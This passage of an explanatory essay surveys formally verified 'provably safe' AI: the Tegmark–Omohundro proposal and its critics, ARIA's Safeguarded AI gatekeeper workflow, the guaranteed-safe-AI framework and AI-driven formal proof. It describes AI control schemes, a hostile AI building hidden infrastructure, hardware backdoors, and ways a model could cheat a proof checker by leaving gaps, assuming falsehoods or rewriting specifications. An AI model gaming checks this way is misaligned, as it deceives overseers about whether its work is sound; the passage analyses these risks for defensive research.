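| A list of banned sequences | Exact as soon as somebody chooses the list |
| "Harm to people" | No agreed formal definition |
| What a new sequence does in a cell, a body and a population | No formal model that predicts it |
| Which molecules the machine makes for a given instruction | No agreed formalism for hardware of this kind |
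| What the sensors can detect | An open problem in the 2023 paper |
| What an attacker can do | Cryptographers have exact definitions for digital attackers, but there is no equivalent for physical ones |

The rule would also have to apply to every synthesiser in the world, including those that laboratories already own. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that their approach depends on global industry standards.

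### Dickson's objections

The most detailed criticism of the proposal, Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), uses the synthesiser as its main example. His basic objection is that a proof concerns a system of symbols, not the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal methods to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

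In the synthesiser example, Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus will do requires simulating it in a human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell of 2 billion atoms, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Even a perfect simulator would need the body's initial state as input, and Dickson doubts that anyone could measure it. His example is a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain. The work took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and people still had to correct the map by hand.

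Even with a proof, the owner of a synthesiser would have to know that the physical machine matched the one in the proof, with the same circuits, no manufacturing defects and no hidden backdoor. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves describe a backdoor in which a saboteur hides a tiny capacitor in a chip, and a rare instruction charges it until it gives the attacker access. In a later discussion, Omohundro gave the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads memory in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows. A model of the chip's digital logic does not include such effects. Dickson concludes that any guarantee about a physical machine would require intensive and continuous inspection.

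He accepts that AI will probably help find proofs, but sees little evidence that it will help much with models and specifications. He argues that experts have already spent millions of hours on the modelling problems, so AI as capable as a human expert would not change much, and help from anything smarter would come too late. This is the weakest part of the essay, because human-level AI could repeat those millions of hours quickly if it can run in very many copies. A better reason for doubt is that biologists also need experiments, which take time no matter how many copies of the AI are running.

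### The replies

One defender replied that Dickson had attacked a claim nobody was making, since the proposal was to check narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make certain known pathogens. That narrower claim appears in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a wider framework paper that Tegmark and Omohundro both co-wrote. But the 2023 paper calls for designs that are provably safe for humans, and Dickson was entitled to read it literally. The narrower checks are feasible, but they would not stop a virus that nobody has listed.

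Omohundro conceded most of Dickson's specific points but disagreed with his conclusions. He accepted that the rarity of formal methods was some evidence of big obstacles, but argued that engineers can design new machines to be easy to verify instead of verifying the ones they already have. He also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience. Critics answered that nobody can calculate everyday phenomena from it. Engineers use a different approximation for each kind of problem and test it by experiment, so knowing the basic laws does not make a synthesiser easy to model.

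His best point was that a proof does not require a simulation. For a weight on a spring, Newton's law gives m·x″ = −k·x, where x is the distance from the rest position. The energy E = ½m·v² + ½k·x² changes at the rate v·(m·x″ + k·x), which is zero, so it stays constant. Since ½k·x² can never exceed E, the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from the rest position. Proving this limit for all future time does not require calculating the motion or measuring the starting state exactly, because an upper limit on the energy is enough. This is a good answer to Dickson's demand for complete data, but the proof holds only as long as nobody pushes the weight. It also depends on knowing a quantity that the spring conserves, and nobody knows a similar quantity for a virus in a human body.

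Replacing exact values with ranges can also produce bounds that are too loose. If x lies between 0 and 1, a calculation that treats the two x's as independent puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. A critic argued that such errors would grow until they made any bound on a large language model useless. Omohundro replied that nobody needs to bound the language model, because the model can be required to produce a simple program and a proof instead. The critic thought this requirement would make an AI "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it applied to every potentially dangerous use.

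Omohundro described his own aim as protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, which is narrower than proving that an AI is safe. One commenter pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own hidden infrastructure, and Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. He hopes for an end state in which all AIs run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the period before that is the riskiest.

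A commenter with experience of provable security in cryptography raised the problem of specification. Cryptographers have often proved a scheme secure and later found that the proof, or their definition of "secure", was wrong. It took them decades to refine definitions of concepts that seem much simpler than safety.

### The bet on an unpickable lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro listed 14 projects that would advance their programme, and one was a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author the 2024 framework paper, called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". He predicted that nobody would try to build it or that the attempt would fail, and offered to bet on it. Omohundro declined, explaining that he was saying the projects should happen and not that they would. Goldhaber accepted and staked $1,000 against $10,000.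 The terms were:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has formally verified that a lock design resists mechanical picking and has made at least three consistent copies.
- If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Hatfield-Dodds wins if they succeed, and Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each gives half his stake to charity.
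- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the lock-pickers may study it beforehand.

In an ordinary lock, the same parts sense the shape of the key and test whether it is correct, and lock-pickers exploit this. Omohundro proposed separating the two functions. Defining "pick" was harder. Commenters asked whether a purpose-built device that opened the lock in some surprising way would count, and one thought that settling this was a large part of the problem. The bettors left disputes to the staff of LessWrong, the forum where they made the bet.

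At these odds, the bet is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. In a later comment, Goldhaber wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining physical and computer systems to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI alone might speed up the work. The first deadline is the end of December 2026.

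### What they have built since

Tegmark's group has worked on software. In a second talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) described "vericoding", in which a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the code and the proof. He reported success rates of 27% to 82% on benchmark tasks, depending on the programming language. With the Beneficial AI Foundation, his group was building open-source tools for this work and verifying Signal, which he said would be the first formally verified messaging app. The 2023 paper had listed encrypted messaging among its easier, well-specified targets. Tegmark did not mention synthesisers, locks or other physical devices in the talk.

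He also conjectured that the share of its knowledge an AI can turn into code grows with its intelligence. His reasoning was that cats cannot write programs, while people can turn a modest part of what they know into code. If he is right, extraction works best on the most powerful systems, and the tools may arrive only when AI becomes dangerous, a concern already raised in the 2023 paper.

Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said proofs of safety in biology would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

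## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme as designed in 2024

ARIA, which funds research that it thinks would not happen without its money, gave Dalrymple £59m over four years to try a smaller version of his plan. In his programme thesis, which ARIA first published in February 2024, Dalrymple kept the Open Agency Architecture's division of labour but applied it to one task at a time, such as balancing an electricity grid. The model then has to cover only the parts of the world that matter for that task.

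ARIA said the programme aimed to give AI the kind of safety guarantee that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Dalrymple wanted it to end with a demonstration, in at least one narrow domain, of AI that beat existing methods on both performance and robustness. The domain had to be one where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. ARIA has since cancelled parts of this design, and it published a new thesis in 2026.

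### The gatekeeper

Companies usually test an AI model before release by asking it a fixed set of questions or having skilled people try to make it misbehave. Dalrymple objects that such tests can reveal a danger but give little confidence that none remains. Testers cannot try every input, and they never see the software that users later build around the model. Dalrymple and colleagues note in their framework paper that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

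Dalrymple wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would hold in every one of an infinite family of starting conditions. The *gatekeeper* is a workflow in which people deploy an AI system only if they have a checked proof of such a limit. It runs as follows:

1. Drafting. Several copies of a large AI model, each trained further for a different job, propose changes to the formal world model and the formal specification. One discusses risks and benefits with the people affected and drafts the specification. Others talk to scientists, read papers or work through data. Dalrymple limits all of these drafting models to roughly human-level ability.
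2. Auditing. Every change goes into a version-control system, and people review each one before accepting it.
3. Training. Another copy of the AI model learns the actual task by trial and error. The training also makes it easier to verify, for example by removing unneeded connections from the network.
4. Proof search. An AI looks for a proof that the trained system stays within the risk limit in all the starting conditions. If the search turns up a case where the system breaks the limit, that case can go back into the training.
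5. Checking. A proof checker, which is itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the proof certificate.
6. Deployment. Only a system whose certificate the checker accepted goes into use.

The limit to human-level ability applies only to drafting. The AI that searches for proofs and the system that does the task could both be far more capable than people. This fits how the gatekeeper checks them. People judge the drafts, and an AI much cleverer than its reviewers might get a flaw past them, but it could not get an invalid proof past a sound proof checker.

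However, the limit restricts how capable the drafting AIs are, not how much they write. Thousands of human-level copies could draft formal models far faster than experts could read them. If people review every change, the speed of the whole workflow is limited by how fast they can check the model and the specification.

Dalrymple also described a version that doesn't require proving anything about the neural network. Before the AI controller takes an action, a fast verifier must certify that a simple backup controller could very probably return the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier cannot do so in time, the backup takes over immediately. It can very probably still recover, because the verifier certified this one step earlier. The method needs a working backup. Engineers can usually provide one for a machine with a safe resting state, but it is less clear what the backup would be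 for an AI that plans a clinical trial.

Other software would compare incoming data with the formal world model while the system runs. It could detect a mismatch like the open window in the thermostat example, where the room stops behaving as the model describes. This would not correct the model, but it could warn people that the guarantee no longer applies.

### Three claims to refute

Dalrymple divided the programme into three Technical Areas and set each one against a claim that sceptics make.

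| Technical Area | The sceptics' claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling ("Scaffolding", TA1) | Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | A tool with which experts who are not mathematicians can write and refine models and specifications of, say, power grids or epidemics |
| Machine learning (TA2) | Even with such a specification, training an AI that provably meets it would not be competitive | A trained controller for an important complex system, tested in simulation, that has proven safety bounds and outperforms controllers without them |
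| Applications (TA3) | Even if such AI existed, the economy would adopt ordinary AI instead | An organisation that keeps such a system running in real use |

The tooling area began with the common modelling language that the Open Agency Architecture had lacked. The language would let users connect a model of an epidemic to a model of an electricity grid to show how a lockdown changes electricity demand. It also had to include neural networks as components. Programme director David Dalrymple wanted researchers to supply the language without building in a list of the kinds of thing that exist. Human-level AI assistants would help experts fill in the content.

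The language would come with a version-controlled database, a proof checker, and an interface for people reading the models. The checker would accept many kinds of certificate, so that an AI could use whichever argument worked. One kind is an invariant, like the thermostat's, and another is a *barrier certificate*, a function that is low in every starting state and high in every dangerous one, and that cannot rise as the system runs. A version for random systems bounds the probability of reaching a dangerous state.

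The three areas also had different rules on secrecy. Work on the tools would be public and open-source, partly because rival countries might one day use them to check each other's certificates. One institution in the UK would do the machine learning behind tight security and publish only what an independent board approved. Dalrymple's reason was that a method for making AI that reliably meets any specification could also be used to make AI that meets a malicious one. Companies in the applications area could keep what they built. One open question he listed was whether strong enough participants for the machine-learning work would be in the UK or come there.

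The thesis has no calendar, only an order for the funding:

1. Theory for the modelling language.
2. Small grants for application teams to learn what customers need, collect data and design tests.
3. Preparatory funding for the machine-learning institution.
4. The database and proof checker.
5. The interface.

The applications originally came last, but Dalrymple moved them to second place after feedback that they were a major source of risk. He expected many part-time application teams at first, then two to four full ones. The early teams would draft their models and specifications by hand, because the AI tools meant to reduce that work did not exist yet.

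Dalrymple compared the cost of a full world model to that of the Large Hadron Collider, and the programme's whole budget is a small fraction of that. He planned to show that the method works in one domain and let others pay for the rest.

### A specification for harm, and an invented grid

Dalrymple's thesis includes an example of a specification that refers to harm in the world and not only to the AI's inputs and outputs. Written out, it is

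P over ω ( for some person v: Harmed(v) in World(AI controls, ω) and not Harmed(v) in World(AI does nothing, ω) ) < 10⁻⁴.

Here ω (omega) stands for one complete set of chance circumstances, such as the weather and every equipment fault on a given day. The model runs the same day twice, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. The probability that someone is harmed in the first run but not in the second must be below 1 in 10,000.

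The grid and numbers in this example are invented. Each day, there is a demand spike with probability 0.02 and, independently, a sensor fault with probability 0.001. The AI-run grid never fails when the sensor works. A failure harms the same people however the grid is run.

| Circumstances | Probability | Grid run by the AI | Grid if the AI does nothing | Counts against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
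| Fault and spike | 0.001 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Always fails | Holds half the time | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fault, no spike | 0.001 × 0.98 = 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | Fails 5% of the time | Never fails | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| No fault | 0.999 | Never fails | Makes no difference | 0 |

The total is 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, so the AI controller passes. If the sensor really fails on 0.002 of days, twice as often as the model assumes, both rows double, the total becomes 1.18 × 10⁻⁴, and the same controller fails. The controller passes only if the fault rate is below about 0.0017. A proof checker would accept a proof of either total, because the arithmetic is correct in both cases. If the model has the wrong fault rate, the checker can therefore pass an unsafe controller.

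AI can instantly run the statistics for estimating a sensor's fault rate, but engineers still have to collect the data. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.0017 a day, they would have to watch one sensor for nearly five years without seeing a fault. They could finish sooner by testing hundreds of sensors at once, provided that the test conditions resemble those on the grid.

The model's structure matters as much as its numbers. Suppose that cold weather causes both spikes and sensor faults, so that a fault is ten times as likely on a day with a spike as it is on average. The overall rates of spikes and faults stay at 0.02 and 0.001, but the probability of both together rises from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the total comes to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. The controller fails, even though every individual rate in the model was right, because the model wrongly assumed that spikes and faults were independent.

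A modeller unsure of the fault rate could enter a range, say 0.0005 to 0.002, and require the proof to hold across the whole range. The checker would reject the controller because of the upper end, and the modeller would have to measure the sensor's fault rate more precisely or give up on the controller. The same choice arose in the Open Agency Architecture, but the measuring is practical for a single grid.

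The formula also depends on two choices that no proof can settle. The first is whether "doing nothing" means that nobody runs the grid or that the present operators carry on. The operators would prevent more failures, so using them as the baseline makes the test harder for the AI to pass. The second is to give the AI no credit for harm it prevents. In the invented example, a spike would bring down an unattended grid half the time whether or not the sensor works, so doing nothing leads to a failure on about 1% of days. With the higher fault rate, the AI causes a failure on about 0.014% of days, some 70 times fewer, and still fails the specification. This rule fits Dalrymple's preference for prohibitions over goals, but a grid operator might reasonably want a different one.

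### *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*

Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, put the programme into a wider family in their framework paper of May 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce together. They add three conditions:

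- The specification encodes how much risk society accepts, ideally as the result of collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This can be a proof certificate, a bound on a probability or an "asymptotic" guarantee, meaning one that becomes exact only as computing time grows without limit.
- The world model covers every future effect of the system and its surroundings that bears on the specification. Where possible, it errs on the side of caution.

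An appendix defines this mathematically. A policy π maps everything the AI has observed and done so far to a probability distribution over its next action. A world model m maps a state and an action to a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next, so it can represent Knightian uncertainty. The specification ψ gives each pair (π, m) a value between 0 and 1, which the verifier calculates or estimates. The system is guaranteed safe if that value falls in a permitted range. For the invented grid, the value is 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the permitted range of anything below 10⁻⁴.

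The condition on the world model is the most demanding. The model must account for future events that could affect whether the lights stay on. The invented model does not meet this condition because it leaves out hackers, who could feed false readings to the sensor.

#### Graded levels

The paper grades each of the three components by how much safety it would provide if built, regardless of how feasible it is to build.

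| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges follow their intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Causal models generated by machine learning and tested against human-made ones | Written in ordinary language and interpreted by an opaque AI | A standard set of tests |
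| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Written by hand, for limited properties that are easy to formalise | Tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | Models proven to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Assembled from parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search with access to the system's internal states |
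| 6 | | Written by hand, for comprehensive properties | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in every context | The methods of levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | As level 7, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a full proof |
| 10 | | | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

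The different levels can coexist in one system. An engineer might use a very strict model for the sensors and a looser one for the customers.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. ARIA's programme allowed a lower level. In a later revision of the programme thesis, Dalrymple widened the machine-learning work to verifiers at levels 7 to 9 because he was unsure whether AI could find the proofs. A level 7 verifier estimates the risk by combining random sampling with a search for worst cases, without having to prove a bound. Its certificate is a record that others can use to check that it followed the procedure.

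In the invented grid, a level 9 verifier would establish that the risk is at most 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ in the model. A level 7 verifier would only produce an estimate of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵. The estimate would converge on the true value as the verifier kept running, but nobody would know how close it currently was. At a risk limit of 1 in 10,000, the dangerous cases are rare by definition, so a sampler can easily miss them. The revised thesis still counted level 7 as a guaranteed safe method, which the paper's broad definition allows.

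#### What AI would contribute, and when

For a system in a known and controlled setting, such as an aircraft, engineers can write the world model by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for systems that deal with the public, the economy or an ecosystem, so they propose using AI. In one approach, language models would write probabilistic programs, which include random choices and so describe a range of possible outcomes. The programs would be fairly readable, and AI would do most of the modelling. Dalrymple and colleagues expect accuracy to be the main difficulty. In another approach, neural networks would learn from data how likely different theories are to be true.

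The thesis also lists more practical jobs for the drafting AI. It could read physical parameters out of spreadsheets, engineering drawings and charts, correct inconsistent data, extract equations from scientific papers, and suggest models from measurements alone. Much of this is clerical work that AI can plausibly make easy, but someone still has to find out whether a model suggested from measurements is correct.

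Dalrymple and colleagues give less support for their expectations about specifications. They describe in detail why harm is hard to define, and why a strong optimiser may satisfy an easily measured stand-in while still doing harm. They write that progress in AI will tend to make good specifications easier to produce, because AI could suggest and criticise them and find cases where two candidates conflict. They do not describe an experiment in which AI has done so.

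"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines an event as harmful to someone if it causes an outcome worse than a normal or "default" one, and an alternative event would have led to something better. Suppose the AI on the invented grid sees a spike coming and could prevent a blackout, but does nothing. By this definition it has done harm, provided that the default is having electricity. By the programme thesis's formula it has not, because that formula compares the outcome with what happens when the AI does nothing. Dalrymple is a lead author of both documents, which were written within months of each other. An AI assistant could point out this disagreement, but people would still have to decide which definition they wanted.

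The proposals for the verifier are the most concrete. An AI would read the whole literature of mathematics and computer science and translate its statements into a formal language (autoformalisation). A second AI would try to prove the translations. If a translated statement could be proved and was as useful as the original for proving other things, the system would treat the translation as correct and train on it. Each AI would generate training data for the other. Dalrymple and colleagues thought that a full version "may be realizable in the coming years", and that it would not require dangerous AI, because the system would deal only with mathematics and never act on the world.

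That is the only one of the three components for which the paper gives even a rough date, and the only one whose results a computer can grade. The training loop can miss a mistranslated theorem, since the theorem may still be true and useful. In mathematics, a definition can be judged by whether it supports many theorems, but there is no obvious equivalent test for a rule about harm to people.

#### Is the world too complicated to model?

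One of the three replies Dalrymple and colleagues give to this objection is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a policy proven safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but small risks add up over many steps, as they did for the Open Agency Architecture. To keep the total risk from model errors below 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be below 1 in 10 million. Similarly, an engineer who thinks there is a 1% chance that the whole grid model is wrong can't claim an overall risk much below 1%, whatever the certificate shows.

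Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that AI can only be dangerous if it can plan reliably in the real world, and that if it can, accurate world models must be possible. But people may not be able to read those models. An AI may predict the world with a network of billions of numbers, which is at best a level 1 or 2 model, while the thesis requires a level 3 model, which people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and suggest allowing for a wide set of possible behaviours instead.

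They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers testing because it seems to assume less, but the assumptions are just as much work to write down.

The paper does offer a good economic argument for accepting that cost. Developers have to repeat thorough tests for each new AI system, whereas a specification and a verification method, once they exist, would serve for the next system too. Releasing a new AI model does not change the grid, but the grid does change for other reasons, and the thesis lists keeping network models up to date with new rooftop solar panels as a separate task.

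### The strategic argument

Using even a working gatekeeper is slower than deploying AI without one, so Dalrymple asked when rival companies or countries would all choose to use it. He answered that a stable agreement was possible if the gatekeeper route took less than 15 years and earned more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

The argument rests on a game in which two players each choose between safe AI, with quantitative guarantees, and unconstrained AI. If a player wins the race with unconstrained AI and there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.1. Both get 0 in a catastrophe. Dalrymple set the probability of a catastrophe at 50% with unconstrained AI and 0.6% with safe AI. A player who chooses safe AI against an unconstrained rival wins 5% of the time.

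Choosing safety costs money only for the T years until the world is safe enough to release the full power of AI. During those years safe AI earns a fraction α₀ of what unconstrained AI would. If γ is the value today of a pound earned next year, the fraction kept overall is

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ.

Dalrymple based γ on the US interest rate at the time, 5.33%. With T at 10 years and α₀ at 16.9%, α is about 66%. The revised thesis describes two further cases, whose payoffs follow from the same assumptions.

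| Case | Years (T) | Value along the way (α₀) | Each player's payoff if both choose safety | Payoff for abandoning safety while the rival keeps to it | Payoff if neither chooses safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people believed in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| What they might believe after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| What would really be true after a successful programme | 10 | 16.9% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

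In the 30-year case, the players prefer racing to a joint commitment to safety. In the other two cases, neither player gains by abandoning an agreement that the other keeps, so the agreement is a Nash equilibrium. But racing is an equilibrium too. In the 10-year case, a player who chooses safety while the other races gets 0.08 instead of 0.28. Each player therefore needs to trust that the other is using safe AI, and Dalrymple hoped that certificates either side could check would provide that trust.

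The plan therefore needs models and specifications to be easy to produce. If safe AI earns 5% of the value, the agreement holds only up to about 14 years, so the thesis's round numbers are right at that limit. Raising the share to 20% extends the limit by about four years. Each valuable use of safe AI needs its own model and specification, so the share depends on how many of these people can write and audit. The date at which the world becomes safe depends on the hardest models, those for defending people against hostile AI. The middle case allows that date to move from 13 years to 14 but not to 15.

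Models and specifications that take less work to make must still be accurate, because the 0.6% chance of catastrophe with safe AI includes the chance that one of them is wrong. In the 13-year case, the agreement fails if the 0.6% rises above about 7%. Hurried auditing could save a year but raise the risk enough that the agreement fails anyway.

The weakest assumption is the 50% chance of catastrophe with unconstrained AI, which Dalrymple chose because it is the least confident estimate for two possible outcomes. The players would act on their own estimates, and even in the 10-year case the agreement is stable only if they put the chance above roughly 34%. A company that believes it is 10% would do better to defect. If players discounted the future at 1% a year instead of 5.33%, they would keep the agreement at any risk above about 9%. Dalrymple's agreement therefore depends on AI making formal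 modelling easier, but easier modelling is far from enough to guarantee it.

### Choosing a first application

Dalrymple listed seven features of a good subject for an early demonstration. Most of them exclude something important.

| Feature | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The problem comes in a range of sizes, from almost trivial to game-changing | One-off problems that nobody can practise on |
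| Scientists already understand it, and people can measure what matters | The effect of a new virus on the human body |
| Small differences at the start do not swamp the outcome | Chaotic systems, such as the weather weeks ahead |
| Users distrust current AI because mistakes are costly | Entertainment, media, advertising and sales |
| The data are free of systematic bias, or there is a plan to deal with it | Models of crime and other social outcomes, without such a plan |
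| Automating it on a large scale would be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year | Small or niche uses |
| Somebody already controls or predicts it, at least roughly | New activities with nothing to compare against |

The requirement that scientists already understand the problem matters most. Dalrymple wanted problems that were difficult because "there's just a lot of moving parts". For these problems, building a formal world model is mostly labour, which AI can greatly reduce. Where scientists do not yet understand the problem, modelling it requires new discoveries, and a drafting assistant limited to human level would have no special advantage in making them.

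His list of possible applications included power dispatch, mobile-phone networks, supply chains, medical devices and aircraft control, which fit these criteria well. It also included epidemics, the climate and research planning, which fit less well because the course of an epidemic depends on how people behave when they are frightened, and nobody knows in advance what research will find.

A demonstration on a power grid would be good evidence that people and AI can write an accurate model of a large engineered system and prove something useful about it. It would be weak evidence about engineered viruses or mass manipulation, which the criteria leave out but a plan to prevent catastrophe has to address. Dalrymple answered that many safeguarded systems together would make society more resilient, so a hostile AI could do less damage. This is plausible for attacks on power, water and communications,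 but a better-run grid would do little to stop a pandemic.

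## How cheap AI has made formal proof

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that one AI should translate the mathematical literature into a formal language while another tried to prove the translations. Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, had already argued in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a system trained this way could learn sophisticated general reasoning, useful for writing software as well as for mathematics. In his July 2019 draft, he predicted that machines would surpass people in general reasoning "in the next decade", or by about 2029, and argued that the best chance of achieving this was to build a superhuman mathematician first.

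### Szegedy's forecast

Szegedy reasoned that anything people can state exactly counts as mathematics, including whether a program is correct and what follows from a physical model. A machine that could reason in every branch of mathematics could therefore learn to reason about any formalised field. It would need a huge number of formal problems to practise on, but people had written few because the work is slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took more than 20 person-years. Almost all mathematics existed only in prose. An automatic translator could turn that prose into practice problems for a prover, and a better prover could fill larger gaps in the translated arguments, so each would improve the other.

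He also listed ways this could fail. The first translator might be too weak to start the process. If the system accepted bad translations too easily, it would train on its own mistakes and get steadily worse. It might fill up with false statements it could never prove, or succeed in one branch of mathematics but never extend to another.

The first results were modest. In 2022 *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, including Szegedy) reported that language models could perfectly translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems into formal statements. By July 2026 AI was helping to settle old conjectures. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that a polynomial map that stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere never sends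 two points to the same place. In Alpöge's example the factor is −2 (the minus sign means that the map also flips orientation), yet the map sends three different points to the same place. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, told Fortune (2026) that the result showed the potential of language models to eventually reach Szegedy's "supermathematician".

The forecast is doing well for mathematics, with three years left, but it is harder to score as a whole. *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, from the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, discusses a milder version, in which autoformalisation could lead to a "human level" mathematical reasoner within a decade, and asks which humans Szegedy had in mind. If he meant Fields Medal winners, nearly all mathematicians would fall short of that standard, and "general reasoning" is even vaguer than "human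 level".

### The propose-and-check loop

Most current systems work by trial and error. A language model receives a formal statement and proposes a proof, or only the next step of one. The proof checker accepts it or returns an error message. The model uses the message to try again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

In the thermostat example, suppose the model first proposes that the temperature always stays between 18 and 22 degrees. The checker reports that two steps fail, because a room at 18 degrees with a cold radiator may fall to 17.8, and a room at 22 with a hot radiator may rise to 22.3. The model adds that the temperature is at least 19.8 whenever the radiator is cold, which fixes the first step but not the second. Its third attempt adds that the temperature is at most 20.3 whenever the radiator is hot, and the checker accepts the proof. The loop needs only plausible guesses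 and precise error messages to find an invariant that a person previously had to work out.

People don't have to trust the model, but they do have to stop it from cheating. Lean lets a user leave a gap in a proof and fill it in later, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, lets a programmer assume something false, from which anything follows. A model could use either to pass the checker, and it could also pass by rewriting the specification to require nothing. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, therefore scanned every answer for such tricks and prevented the models from changing the specification. They also worried that a model might open a comment in one part of its answer and close it in another, so that the checker would skip the specification in between, but no model did this.

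Developers can also use the checker's verdict to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to repeat whatever earned it a reward, and here only a proof that the checker accepts earns the reward. The model can therefore practise on millions of problems without a human marker. Checking one proof takes almost no computation, but a search runs the checker many times. Bursuc and colleagues note that Harmonic, an AI mathematics company, used half a million processors to run Lean for its work on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

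### AlphaProof and its successors

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained to find proofs in Lean, is the best-documented example. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how it works. A neural network suggests next steps, and a search program follows the promising ones. In training, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove millions of problems that another AI had translated from ordinary language into Lean.

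This use of autoformalisation avoids one of the failures Szegedy feared. A mistranslated problem differs from the one its author meant, but it is still an exact statement and any proof of it is still valid, so AlphaProof could learn correct mathematics from it. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variations of each and trained on those before trying the original again.

Google DeepMind (2024) tested AlphaProof on that year's Olympiad, together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry system. They solved four of the six problems, the equivalent of a silver medal. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, far longer than the contestants had. According to Nature Asia (2025), the AlphaProof researchers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

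Other systems soon surpassed these results. Seed-Prover, with a companion system for geometry, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. It also scored 99.6% on MiniF2F, a standard set of formal competition problems on which the best system scored about 50% in mid-2024. As of 2026, Lean runs a public leaderboard of hard formalisation problems, where the top entry, Axiom Prover, has solved 264. Axiom Math, which built it, is one of several start-ups in this field that have attracted mathematicians away from universities, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

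AI has also taken over large formalisation projects that people started. Slides published by the Topos Institute (2026) list one on the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out, as completed by autoformalisation. The speaker cautions that in the 2025 advances, people still checked and corrected translations and wrote out proofs in extra detail by hand. The speaker also describes the cost of formalising the whole mathematical literature through human collaboration as prohibitive.

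### New theorems with Lean proofs

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The results run to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. An internal version of GPT-6 Astra found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that staff helped with the manuscripts and the formalisation but that the mathematical arguments came from the AI.

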